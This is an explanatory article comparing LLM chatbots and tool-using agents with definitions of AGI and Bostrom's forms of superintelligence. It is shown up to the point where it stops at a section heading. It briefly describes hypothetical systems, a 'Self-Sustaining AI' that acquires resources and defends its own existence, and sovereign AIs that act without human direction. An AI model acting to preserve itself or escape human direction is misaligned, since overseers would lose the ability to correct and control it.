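# How today's large language models differ from AGI and from a superintelligence that needs no human input

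## What a chatbot does, and what "human input" means

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict the next piece of text, then to follow instructions and solve problems. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on LLMs. Most people know these models as chatbots. A person writes a message, the model replies, and nothing more happens until the person writes again.

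Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though researchers dispute the exact definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His definition covers only ability, but people who imagine a superintelligence usually also picture a system that chooses its own projects and carries them out without anyone's help. A chatbot is less capable than this imagined system and more dependent on people, and evidence about one of these differences can be weak evidence about the other.

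### One request, step by step

When someone types "Hello, Claude" into a chat, the software usually adds standing instructions from the developer, and the combined text is the prompt. The software converts the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a fragment of a word. The model takes in this sequence and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) that many applications can show the reply as it forms because the tokens arrive one after another.

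Generation stops when the model outputs a token that marks the end of the reply, or when the reply reaches a length limit. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, shows the record of such an exchange, which lists 12 input tokens, 6 output tokens, the text "Hello!", and the reason for stopping. Once the reply ends, no computation runs on the conversation until another message arrives.

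Newer models often use the same mechanism to generate intermediate text before the visible reply, which the companies call "thinking". In another of Anthropic's examples, the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter but is billed for 32 output tokens, because the thinking counts too. A model can spend a long time on a hard question this way, but the thinking begins and ends within the call.

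### What carries over to the next conversation

What a model learned in training sits in its weights, the numbers that determine which tokens it rates as likely. Ordinary use does not change them. Someone who corrects a chatbot's mistake on Monday has not taught the weights anything, and a stranger who asks the same question on Tuesday may well get the same mistake. (A company may later use conversations to train a new model, where its terms allow this. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, another programmers' guide, rules it out for data that customers send through the programming interface, unless they explicitly consent.)

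Everything else has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can consider at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens for the company's newest models and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million would be around 2,500 pages. However, Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows.

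A plain model keeps nothing from one call to the next, even within a conversation. OpenAI describes each text request as "independent and stateless" and gives a knock-knock joke as an example. To get the model to respond to "Orange", the program must also resend "knock knock" and "Who's there?". The program can even send a made-up history, since the model has no record of its own to check it against. According to Anthropic, a programmer can write the model's earlier replies by hand, and the model will continue from them.

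Commercial products hide most of this. Both companies can store a conversation on their servers so that a program sends only the newest message, but OpenAI still charges for all the earlier tokens in a linked series of responses. ChatGPT's memory of past chats also works through text. According to OpenAI's help page, relevant information from old conversations "may be added to new ones".

One part of that memory system is a partial exception to the claim that nothing runs between messages. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes a background process that goes through a user's chat history and revises a set of notes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. User messages don't trigger the individual revisions, but OpenAI's engineers built the process and decided what it is for, and users can read and correct the summary it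 produces.

### The same model as an agent

An agent is an LLM that has tools and runs in a loop, so that it takes many steps toward a goal without a new message from a person at each one. The software that runs the loop is the harness. It calls the model, passes it tools and keeps its notes. "The model never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The model can only output text, and some of that text takes the form of a structured request, such as a request to open a certain file. The loop then goes like this:

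1. The harness sends the model the person's request, together with descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model outputs either a message for the person or a request for a tool.
3. If the output is a tool request, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The harness calls the model again with the longer prompt, and the process returns to step 2. When the model outputs a message with no tool request in it, the loop ends and control goes back to the person.

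Bolin describes this sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes essentially the same one for Claude Code, the company's own coding agent.

Suppose a programmer uses a chatbot to fix a website login page that rejects some correct passwords. The programmer might start by describing the bug and pasting in the file that looks responsible. The model replies that the cause is probably in a second file, so the programmer finds that file and pastes it in too. The programmer copies the model's corrected code into the project and runs the tests. One fails, so the programmer pastes the error into the chat. The next version passes the tests but breaks one of the project's formatting rules, so the programmer pastes in that error as well, and the model's fourth reply fixes it. The programmer has written four messages, opened every file, made every edit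 and run every test.

ByteByteGo's newsletter article *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes the same sort of job for an agent. The programmer writes one line, "fix the bug in the auth module" (the part of the program that handles logins). The agent might then read several files, run the tests to see what fails, edit the code, run the tests again, fix a formatting error and run the tests once more. If it reads two files, it makes seven tool calls. If the model also requests only one tool at a time, the harness calls the model eight times for the programmer's one message. Seven of those calls end in a tool request, and the last ends in a report to the programmer.

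Both versions can use the same weights. In the three messages that disappeared, a person was passing files and error reports to the model, which the harness now does. In the remaining message, the person tells the model what to fix.

An agent may need more than one message from the user. Its final output may be a question, as Bolin points out, and Codex's prompt includes instructions on when to ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents that pause for human feedback at checkpoints or when they get stuck, and harnesses that stop after a set number of rounds. It also calls human review "crucial" for checking that a repair suits the wider system, since code that passes its tests can still be wrong for the project. That advice dates from late 2024, and agents have improved a great deal since, so it is better evidence of how people design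 these systems than of how much checking today's agents need.

Long jobs can fill the context window. According to Bolin, an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in response to one message, and each result makes the prompt longer. When the prompt passes a certain size, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. This lets the task continue when it would otherwise run out of room, but the shorter version may leave out details that matter later.

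The message that starts the loop doesn't have to come from a person. A timer or another program can send it, and a developer could write a harness that answers every finished turn with an instruction to keep going. The number of human messages is therefore only a rough measure of dependence on people. For example, if an agent starts work at 2 a.m. every night, somebody chose the hour and wrote the instruction, perhaps months ago.

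### Four kinds of human input

"Human input" can mean four things: setting the goal, giving help or approval during the task, supplying data and feedback in training, and providing upkeep (hardware, money, software and permission to run). A system can do without one of these and depend entirely on another. The right-hand column of the table describes the superintelligence of popular imagination and is not a forecast.

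| Human input | Chatbot | Long-running agent | Imagined superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | In nearly every message | At the start, or in a standing instruction | Not needed; it would choose its own goals |
| Help or approval during the task | Constant; the person carries out the steps | Occasional questions, permissions and review | Not needed |
| Data and feedback in training | Needed before release | Needed before release, including practice with tools | Needed for its first version, but not afterwards |
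| Upkeep | Needed | Needed, and a long run uses more of it | Not needed; it would secure its own |

The move from chatbot to agent mostly affects how much people help during the task, and has less effect on who sets the goal. An agent told to fix a login bug chooses many smaller goals along the way, such as finding the file and reproducing the failure, but they all serve the goal a person gave it.

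Training is easy to overlook because it happens before anyone uses the model. Anthropic reports that it optimized Claude on thousands of successful runs with certain standard tools, which is why Claude uses them more reliably than customers' own equivalents. The agent's ability to work alone therefore depends partly on people who chose the tools and decided what counted as a successful run. People no longer do all the work of training directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers now routinely use AI tools to write training code and generate artificial training data.

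Every system in use today depends on upkeep. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts companies' announced data-centre investments at hundreds of billions of dollars. A provider also charges for each call in an agent's loop. If the account runs out of money or the provider cuts off access, an agent halfway through a hundred-step task stops at the next call, however capable the model is.

For a hypothetical superintelligence, "no human input" can only sensibly mean that the system needs nothing further from people after some point. If its ancestors were LLMs, they learned from an enormous quantity of human writing. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require even that much independence, because a system could outthink everyone alive and still do nothing until somebody sent it a prompt.

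### Range of ability and autonomy

Systems can be compared on two scales, range of ability and autonomy. Range of ability is how many kinds of cognitive task a system can do, and how well. Autonomy is how far it acts without people setting its goals, helping it or approving its actions. A thermostat runs unattended for years but does only one thing. A chatbot can discuss tax law, translate a poem and explain a proof within an hour, but it needs a new message for each task. In the login example, the harness made the model much more autonomous without changing its weights.

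Researchers who study agents also treat autonomy as a separate property. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, list it as one of five dimensions, along with interaction with an environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. They also find that the field has no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the LLM directs its own process and choice of tools. Under either definition, an agent can work on a task that somebody else chose, and OpenAI's phrase "on your behalf" more or less implies that somebody else did choose it.

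"Chatbot" is now too narrow a word for what people do with LLMs. *From Language to Action* (Chowa, Alvi et al., 2025), a review of 108 papers, describes a shift from models that generate text inside a larger application to models that plan, make decisions and use tools, in fields from software development to drug discovery. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents that take many steps in real-world settings "under sparse human supervision". Some systems are neither chatbots nor agents. For example, a company may use an LLM to sort customers' emails into refund requests and technical questions, with ordinary code determining what happens next. Anthropic calls this arrangement a workflow. It involves no conversation, and the model controls very little of the process.

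The two scales affect each other. Tools that let an agent act alone also widen what it can do. A search tool, for example, lets a model find today's prices. Unsupervised work also takes more ability than the same work under supervision, because errors compound. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and never catches its own mistakes would finish a hundred-step task without error only about 37% of the time, if the errors are independent. A person who checks the work every ten steps can rescue many of the failed runs. Without that person, the system has to notice and fix its own mistakes, and the test results in the login example are partly there to help it do that.

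## How researchers define AGI

Most definitions of AGI specify how wide a range of abilities a machine must have, and only a few also require autonomy. The definitions differ in whom they compare the machine with, which tasks they count, and whether the machine must already be able to do those tasks or only to learn them. A system can therefore be AGI under one definition and fall well short under another.

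### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technologies. *Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), quotes his definition: AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Most later definitions leave out the comparison with the brain's complexity. Morris and colleagues point out that the neural networks behind LLMs do well without learning the way people do.

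Shane Legg came up with the same term in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote. He suggested it for a book by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, which came out in 2007 with the term as its title. In the book, AGI means systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve complex problems in a variety of contexts and learn to solve problems they didn't know about when they were created.

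*Artificial General Intelligence* includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, but it's unclear how much. "Self-control" could mean choosing one's own projects, or just keeping one's own reasoning on track.

Legg and Goertzel also popularized a simpler description, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. It doesn't include self-control, and most later definitions are closer to it than to the book's definition. Morris and colleagues note that it doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Much of the later disagreement is about how to specify them.

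### Achieving goals across environments

Legg went on to define intelligence mathematically. He and Marcus Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and looked for common features. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An "agent" here is anything that takes in information and responds with actions, including people, animals, chatbots and LLMs with tools.

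The range matters because a narrow system can be excellent at one task and useless once that task changes. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would need a lot of human work before it could play at all.

In the formal version, the agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and a correct guess earns a reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent learns this after some rounds and changes its guess.

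An agent's overall intelligence is then its expected reward, added up over every environment, with simpler environments counting for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its "universal intelligence", a single number.
- $\mu$ is one environment. $E$ is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
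- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one that takes 3 bits to describe (weight 1/8) and a complex one that takes 10 (weight 1/1,024). An agent with an expected reward of 0.8 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one scores 0.1. An agent with an expected reward of 0.4 in the simple environment and the maximum of 1 in the complex one scores only about 0.051.

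The weights are the most disputable part of this definition. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter base theirs on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. They defend this choice by arguing that intelligence tests already reward the same preference. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. This is decent evidence about what people call intelligent, but it doesn't show that success in simple environments matters most. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses Legg and Hutter's link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

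The measure is also hard to use in practice because no program can compute $K$ exactly. Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback and suggest substitutes for $K$ that also take a program's running time into account. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) offers a version of the measure that a computer can run.

The formula does not measure independence from people. The agent's goal comes from outside, as reward. Legg and Hutter considered giving the agent complete control over its own rewards and concluded that this would make the framework meaningless, because a perfect agent could give itself the maximum reward forever. The environment also always moves first, so the agent never has to initiate anything. A system could therefore have very high universal intelligence while pursuing only goals that somebody else had set.

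### Learning new skills efficiently

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that tests of skill don't measure intelligence, because developers who know a task in advance can get a high score on it by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. He defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure has to account for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the new tasks differ from the ones it practised.

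Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 rounds and the other after 20 million. A test of playing strength would give them the same score, but Chollet's measure would score the system that needed 20 rounds far higher.

Chollet's disagreement with Legg and Hutter is clearest for a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined, which holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter answer that such a machine would be intelligent if it really did well across a wide range of environments, however absurdly inefficient it was. On Chollet's measure it should get almost no credit, because it had all its skill from the start.

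Chollet also thinks human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, and he compares it to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, a much wider range of activities than the human body evolved for, but even a fit person could not function on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route. People reason well about shapes in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four.

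Chollet therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt at an absolute scale. He argues that general intelligence comes in degrees and only makes sense relative to a set of tasks. The tasks people care about are, in his view, the only set anyone can currently assess. A fair test would assume only the knowledge humans seem to be born with, about objects, agents, small numbers and basic geometry. It would avoid language, and also games such as chess that a test-taker may have practised.

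*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that learning efficiency covers everything people ordinarily mean by intelligence, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Legg and Hutter had already raised this difficulty by asking whether a young child, who may learn faster than an adult but makes more mistakes, is as intelligent. Chollet answers that skill is only the output of intelligence. That's a reasonable way to use the word, but someone who needs their accounts done this week will care mostly about skill.

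### Doing the work that people are paid for

Other definitions use jobs as the standard. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson wrote in 2005 that systems with true human-level intelligence "should be able to perform the tasks for which humans get paid" (quoted in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*). OpenAI's charter (2018) defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is more demanding than Nilsson's version because the systems have to outperform people, though the word "most" allows exceptions.

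OpenAI's charter is also unusual in making autonomy an explicit condition. It doesn't specify which kinds of human input a "highly autonomous" system may still use. A system that completed a manager's daily assignments without help would arguably qualify, even though it relied on people for its goals and electricity.

This approach is attractive because it doesn't depend on how a system works inside, and wages and prices are readily available measures. Morris and colleagues worry that it leaves out abilities with no clear price, such as emotional intelligence. They allow that the economy may reward these indirectly, since emotional intelligence could make someone a better chief executive. They also object that a system has to be deployed to realize economic value, and laws or customs could prevent a capable system from being deployed. To fix this, they suggest asking whether a system could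 do the work rather than whether it is doing it.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues against using money as the test at all. It mentions reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered counting an AI as AGI if it could generate 100 billion dollars in profit, and responds that the iPhone can generate billions without being generally intelligent. This is a good argument against a profit threshold, but it has much less force against the wording of OpenAI's charter, because an iPhone doesn't outperform people at most jobs.

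Goldfeder and colleagues argue that nobody could check whether a system had met the charter's definition, because an evaluator would face an ever-growing list of tasks. Testing a sample of occupations would make the evaluation manageable, but the result would depend on the sample.

### Matching human cognition

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if its abilities "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They reason that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that psychologists have spent more than a century working out what human intelligence consists of. They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups mental abilities by how people's scores on different tests correlate.

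From this they take ten areas, each worth 10% of an overall score:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

A score of 100% means AGI, defined as matching what one well-educated person can typically do, not the combined expertise of all educated people. Mathematics contributes at most 10%, even if a system is the world's best mathematician, so a system can't make up for a poor memory by excelling elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total of 90% could still hide a complete inability to store new memories, and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

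In 2007, Legg and Hutter objected to an earlier proposal of this type. Human intelligence tests assume that the test-taker isn't just a collection of special-purpose programs for answering test questions. That is a safe assumption about a person but not about a computer, which could get a respectable IQ score and be almost useless at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues try to guard against this by defining each ability through a task description instead of a fixed set of questions. Evaluators can then reword questions or write new ones, and passing an existing dataset usually isn't enough. These precautions should catch a system that has memorized the tests, but they can't show that abilities occur together in machines as they do in people.

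Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also break human cognition into ten parts, but choose different ones. Their list includes attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking). They say a system "capable of exhibiting all the cognitive capabilities that humans have" would be a historic milestone. They propose testing the AI and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education on the same unpublished tasks. They set no single pass mark. A system above the sample's median on all ten parts would probably do well in many real situations, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

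Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still have to establish empirically how these faculties relate to performance on real tasks. They consider it necessary to also test a system in its actual job.

Neither framework requires AGI to be independent of people. Burnell and colleagues treat what a system tends to do separately from what it can do. Hendrycks and colleagues have separate names for more independent systems, which they think could arrive before or after AGI. A "Self-Sustaining AI" could run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and a "Recursive AI" could, without human input, carry out all the research needed to build a much better AI.

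### Levels instead of a single finish line

Morris and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a scale. They compare it to the levels of driving automation, which let people discuss partly automated cars without first agreeing on what a "self-driving car" is. The scale measures performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarizes the upper levels.

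| Level | Performance required on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all people |

Level 0 is for things that aren't AI, such as a calculator. From Level 2 upwards, a system is compared with people who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A system that reaches a level only in a limited area is rated "narrow". For example, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is rated Virtuoso Narrow AI.

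Morris and colleagues use the scale to compare other definitions. They match Legg's "cognitive tasks that people can typically do" to Competent AGI, and the definition in OpenAI's charter to Virtuoso AGI, two levels higher. In September 2023, they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI. Models have improved so much since then that the rating now mainly illustrates how the scale works.

AGI on this scale doesn't require the ability to do physical tasks, but it does require metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for clarification or help. The last requirement conflicts with the popular picture of a machine that never needs help. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, so a system can have a high performance level and little autonomy.

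Lassiter and Bent report that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this scale because it treats generality as all or nothing. A system that has mastered two kinds of task and one that has mastered a third of all human tasks would both be "narrow". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead propose five degrees of generality, based on how many different tasks a system has mastered. The original framework partly addresses the problem, because Morris and colleagues want developers to publish the levels a model reaches on different tasks, which would show the difference between two systems that are both labelled "narrow".

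### The argument over the word "general"

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, sort definitions by two questions. The first is whether the system must already be able to do tasks or must be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: any task, any important task, any task humans can do, or any important task humans can do. OpenAI's charter refers to doing important human tasks, while Chollet's definition refers to learning human tasks. Neither question concerns autonomy, so a system that waits for instructions and one that chooses its own projects can fall into the same category.

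Some definitions fit the scheme badly. Goldfeder and colleagues describe Legg and Hutter as emphasizing ability over adaptability, but an agent in an unknown environment usually has to learn the environment's rules before it can collect much reward. In the coin game, for example, an agent does well with biased coins mostly by noticing the bias.

Some researchers want the field to drop "AGI" as its goal. They argue that people aren't general. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, yet a program that beats him isn't especially hard to write. In their view, people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive the tasks they are unable to do. They conclude that it is inconsistent to define AGI by human ability and call that ability "general".

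They also argue that a definition that really does cover every task fails because no system with finite resources could meet it. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that any two optimization methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. This objection seems too hasty when applied to Legg and Hutter, because the theorem gives every problem equal weight, whereas their formula gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. The formula also produces a score, and an agent can score well without performing well in every environment.

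Goldfeder and colleagues propose a replacement goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. They expect specialized systems to reach this goal sooner than a single generalist, and argue that different systems should handle protein folding and laundry, for example.

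In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, means acting well across all computable environments. Hassabis claims that the brain is general in a weaker sense, as a general-purpose computer is. With enough time, memory and data, the brain could learn anything computable.

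Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two kinds of intelligence and say that people have neither. Even if a brain could in principle compute anything, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

The two sides disagree partly because Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn with resources that nobody has, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what people manage in practice. Most definitions of AGI don't depend on either claim. They only require a machine to match people on the things people do, and the existence of people shows that this much breadth is possible. The remaining objection is to the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate that this will be seen as a dispute about wording, and respond that a misleading name for a whole field's goal can lead researchers to imitate people instead of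 building something more useful.

Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they haven't defined which tasks count as useful for SAI. Somebody also has to choose the tasks used to measure the speed of learning, which brings back some of the difficulty they found in OpenAI's charter. And SAI requires a system that can learn to beat people at any human task, which is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI set, so changing the name wouldn't bring the goal any closer.

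### The view that LLMs are already AGI

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that models such as GPT-4 were already AGI. As Morris and colleagues summarize the argument, generality is the key property of AGI, and these models were general enough because they could discuss a wide range of topics, carry out many kinds of task, work in several languages, handle images as well as text, and learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but think a model must also perform well. By their standard, a model that attempts every kind of mathematics but is often wrong isn't yet general.

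Better models have weakened that objection, and the claim has returned, as in the 2026 *Nature* article "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear" by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks. Goldfeder and colleagues disagree, citing Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. They take the test to show that language alone isn't enough for intelligence and that people adapt well to unfamiliar places. But the test also requires a body, and several of the main definitions deliberately leave out physical tasks, so an LLM's inability to make coffee doesn't show whether it meets those definitions.

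In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined one version of the claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones tested it against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the definitions based on task performance. It failed under the levels framework, the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet's approach. The economic definitions gave no clear answer without data on whether AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, and the evidence is now old, so the results are more useful for showing how the answer depends on the definition than for judging today's models.

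Whether a system counts as AGI can depend as much on whom it is compared with as on which tasks are chosen. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one definition under which an AI must perform "all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans". A system could pass Hendrycks and colleagues' test, which uses a well-educated adult as the comparison, and still fall far short of that definition.

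### One imagined system, eleven definitions

The last column of the table gives a judgement on how a hypothetical expert answerer would fare under each definition, including that of SAI, although SAI is meant to replace AGI. This system answers questions in any field as well as a leading specialist would, in text, speech or pictures. It learns quickly from what people tell it and remembers it. It has no body and takes no action other than answering when asked.

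| Definition | Comparison group | Doing or learning | Physical tasks | Autonomy required | Does the answerer qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | The human brain | Both | Probably | Not stated | Probably not |
| Nilsson, 2005 | Paid workers | Doing | Implied | Not stated | No |
| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | None | Both | Not stated | Yes, "autonomous self-control" | Doubtful |
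| Legg and Hutter | None; an absolute scale | Doing, which often takes learning | Any that a computer could simulate | No; the goal comes from outside | It gets a score; there is no pass mark |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | People, at most paid work | Doing | Unclear | Yes, "highly autonomous" | No |
| Chollet | People | Learning | No | No | Depends on how efficiently it learns |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | None | Doing, with some learning | No | No | Yes |
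| Morris and colleagues | Skilled adults | Both | No | No; a separate scale | Yes, at a high level |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Doing, including storing new memories | No | No | Yes |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with a secondary education | Both | Motor control is on the list | No | Nearly |
| Goldfeder and colleagues (SAI) | People, whom it must exceed | Learning | Yes | Not stated | No |

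Some of the failures are unrelated to autonomy. The answerer can't do many of Nilsson's paid tasks because they require physical work. OpenAI's charter is less clear about whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI didn't mean to include it, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021, but that decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI meant when it wrote the charter in 2018.

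Under the charter, the answerer's main problem is that it could explain how to do most jobs but wouldn't do any of them. A harness might fix this without changing the weights, just as the agent in the login example took over the programmer's copying and testing. Whether the answerer counts as AGI would then depend on whether "system" means the model alone or the model together with its software. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its tools. They concede that a model's intelligence then depends partly on the harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

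If the answerer forgot everything between conversations, as a plain LLM does, it could score at most 90% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and would no longer count as AGI. The change would hardly affect how it fares under the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it already failed for a different reason.

Even the definitions that require autonomy cover only part of what people mean by "no human input". None of the eleven definitions explicitly requires a system to choose its own goals, improve without human data and feedback, or secure its own hardware and money.

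## Whether a superintelligence would have to act on its own

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) does not include autonomy. Many researchers nevertheless expect very capable systems to eventually act on their own, and most of their arguments depend on what people choose to build.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence, which the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, defines in separate reference entries. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (*Speed superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains (*Collective superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind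 and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (*Quality superintelligence*).

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, explains quality superintelligence by comparing people with other animals. A dog with a thousand years to think would still not learn algebra. The forms of superintelligence suit different tasks. Grace points out that a person who worked ten times faster would find a fact online ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel would find it only slightly sooner. Bostrom expects that each form could eventually create the others.

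None of the three forms determines who sets the goals. A machine that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person would do a day's worth of human thinking in about nine seconds, and it could do so in reply to a question and then stop, as a chatbot does. A collective of a million LLMs could likewise work only on tasks that a human manager assigned.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom also sorts advanced AI by how people would use it. Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014) summarizes his categories. Suppose people want a vaccine for a new disease:

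- An **oracle** only answers questions. It would describe how to make the vaccine, and people would do the rest.
- A **genie** carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. It would arrange the laboratory work, deliver the vaccine and stop.
- A **sovereign** acts autonomously in the world, possibly in pursuit of very long-term objectives. If its objective were to reduce disease, it might start on the vaccine before anyone asked.
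- A **tool** is a system that its designers did not build to pursue goals. It might rank possible vaccine ingredients for a scientist, much as a navigation app ranks routes for a driver.

An oracle could answer questions better than any person and still depend on people to ask them. Bostrom's example of a narrow superintelligent oracle is a calculator, which is better than anyone at arithmetic but does no sums until someone presses the keys. A thermostat, by contrast, can run unattended for years but has very little ability.

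Grace notes that even an AI with an ordinary office job would count as a "sovereign" if it made its own decisions. A sovereign doesn't necessarily choose its own final goals. Its builders may have given it the goal of reducing disease and left it to decide everything else.

Bostrom thinks there is little difference between a genie and a sovereign. For example, a genie given the command "eradicate malaria" could work for decades without needing another. He also thinks that each kind of system could more or less imitate the others. A program could repeatedly query an oracle about what to do next and carry out the answers, which is roughly how a harness turns an LLM into an agent.

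Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described the same small difference in 2012. In his account, a tool and an agent both work out which action would score best, but the tool displays the action and the agent executes it. Programmers can often turn one into the other by changing only that last step.

Grace suggests comparing these systems by how far they pursue goals and how much ongoing human direction they receive. She regards the two as rough substitutes, because a machine that people direct closely has less need to direct itself. As one exception, she imagines an AI that continually reads scientific papers and writes good popular science books, without trying to achieve anything further. It would need almost no supervision and have hardly any goals.

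### Autonomy as the role of the AI

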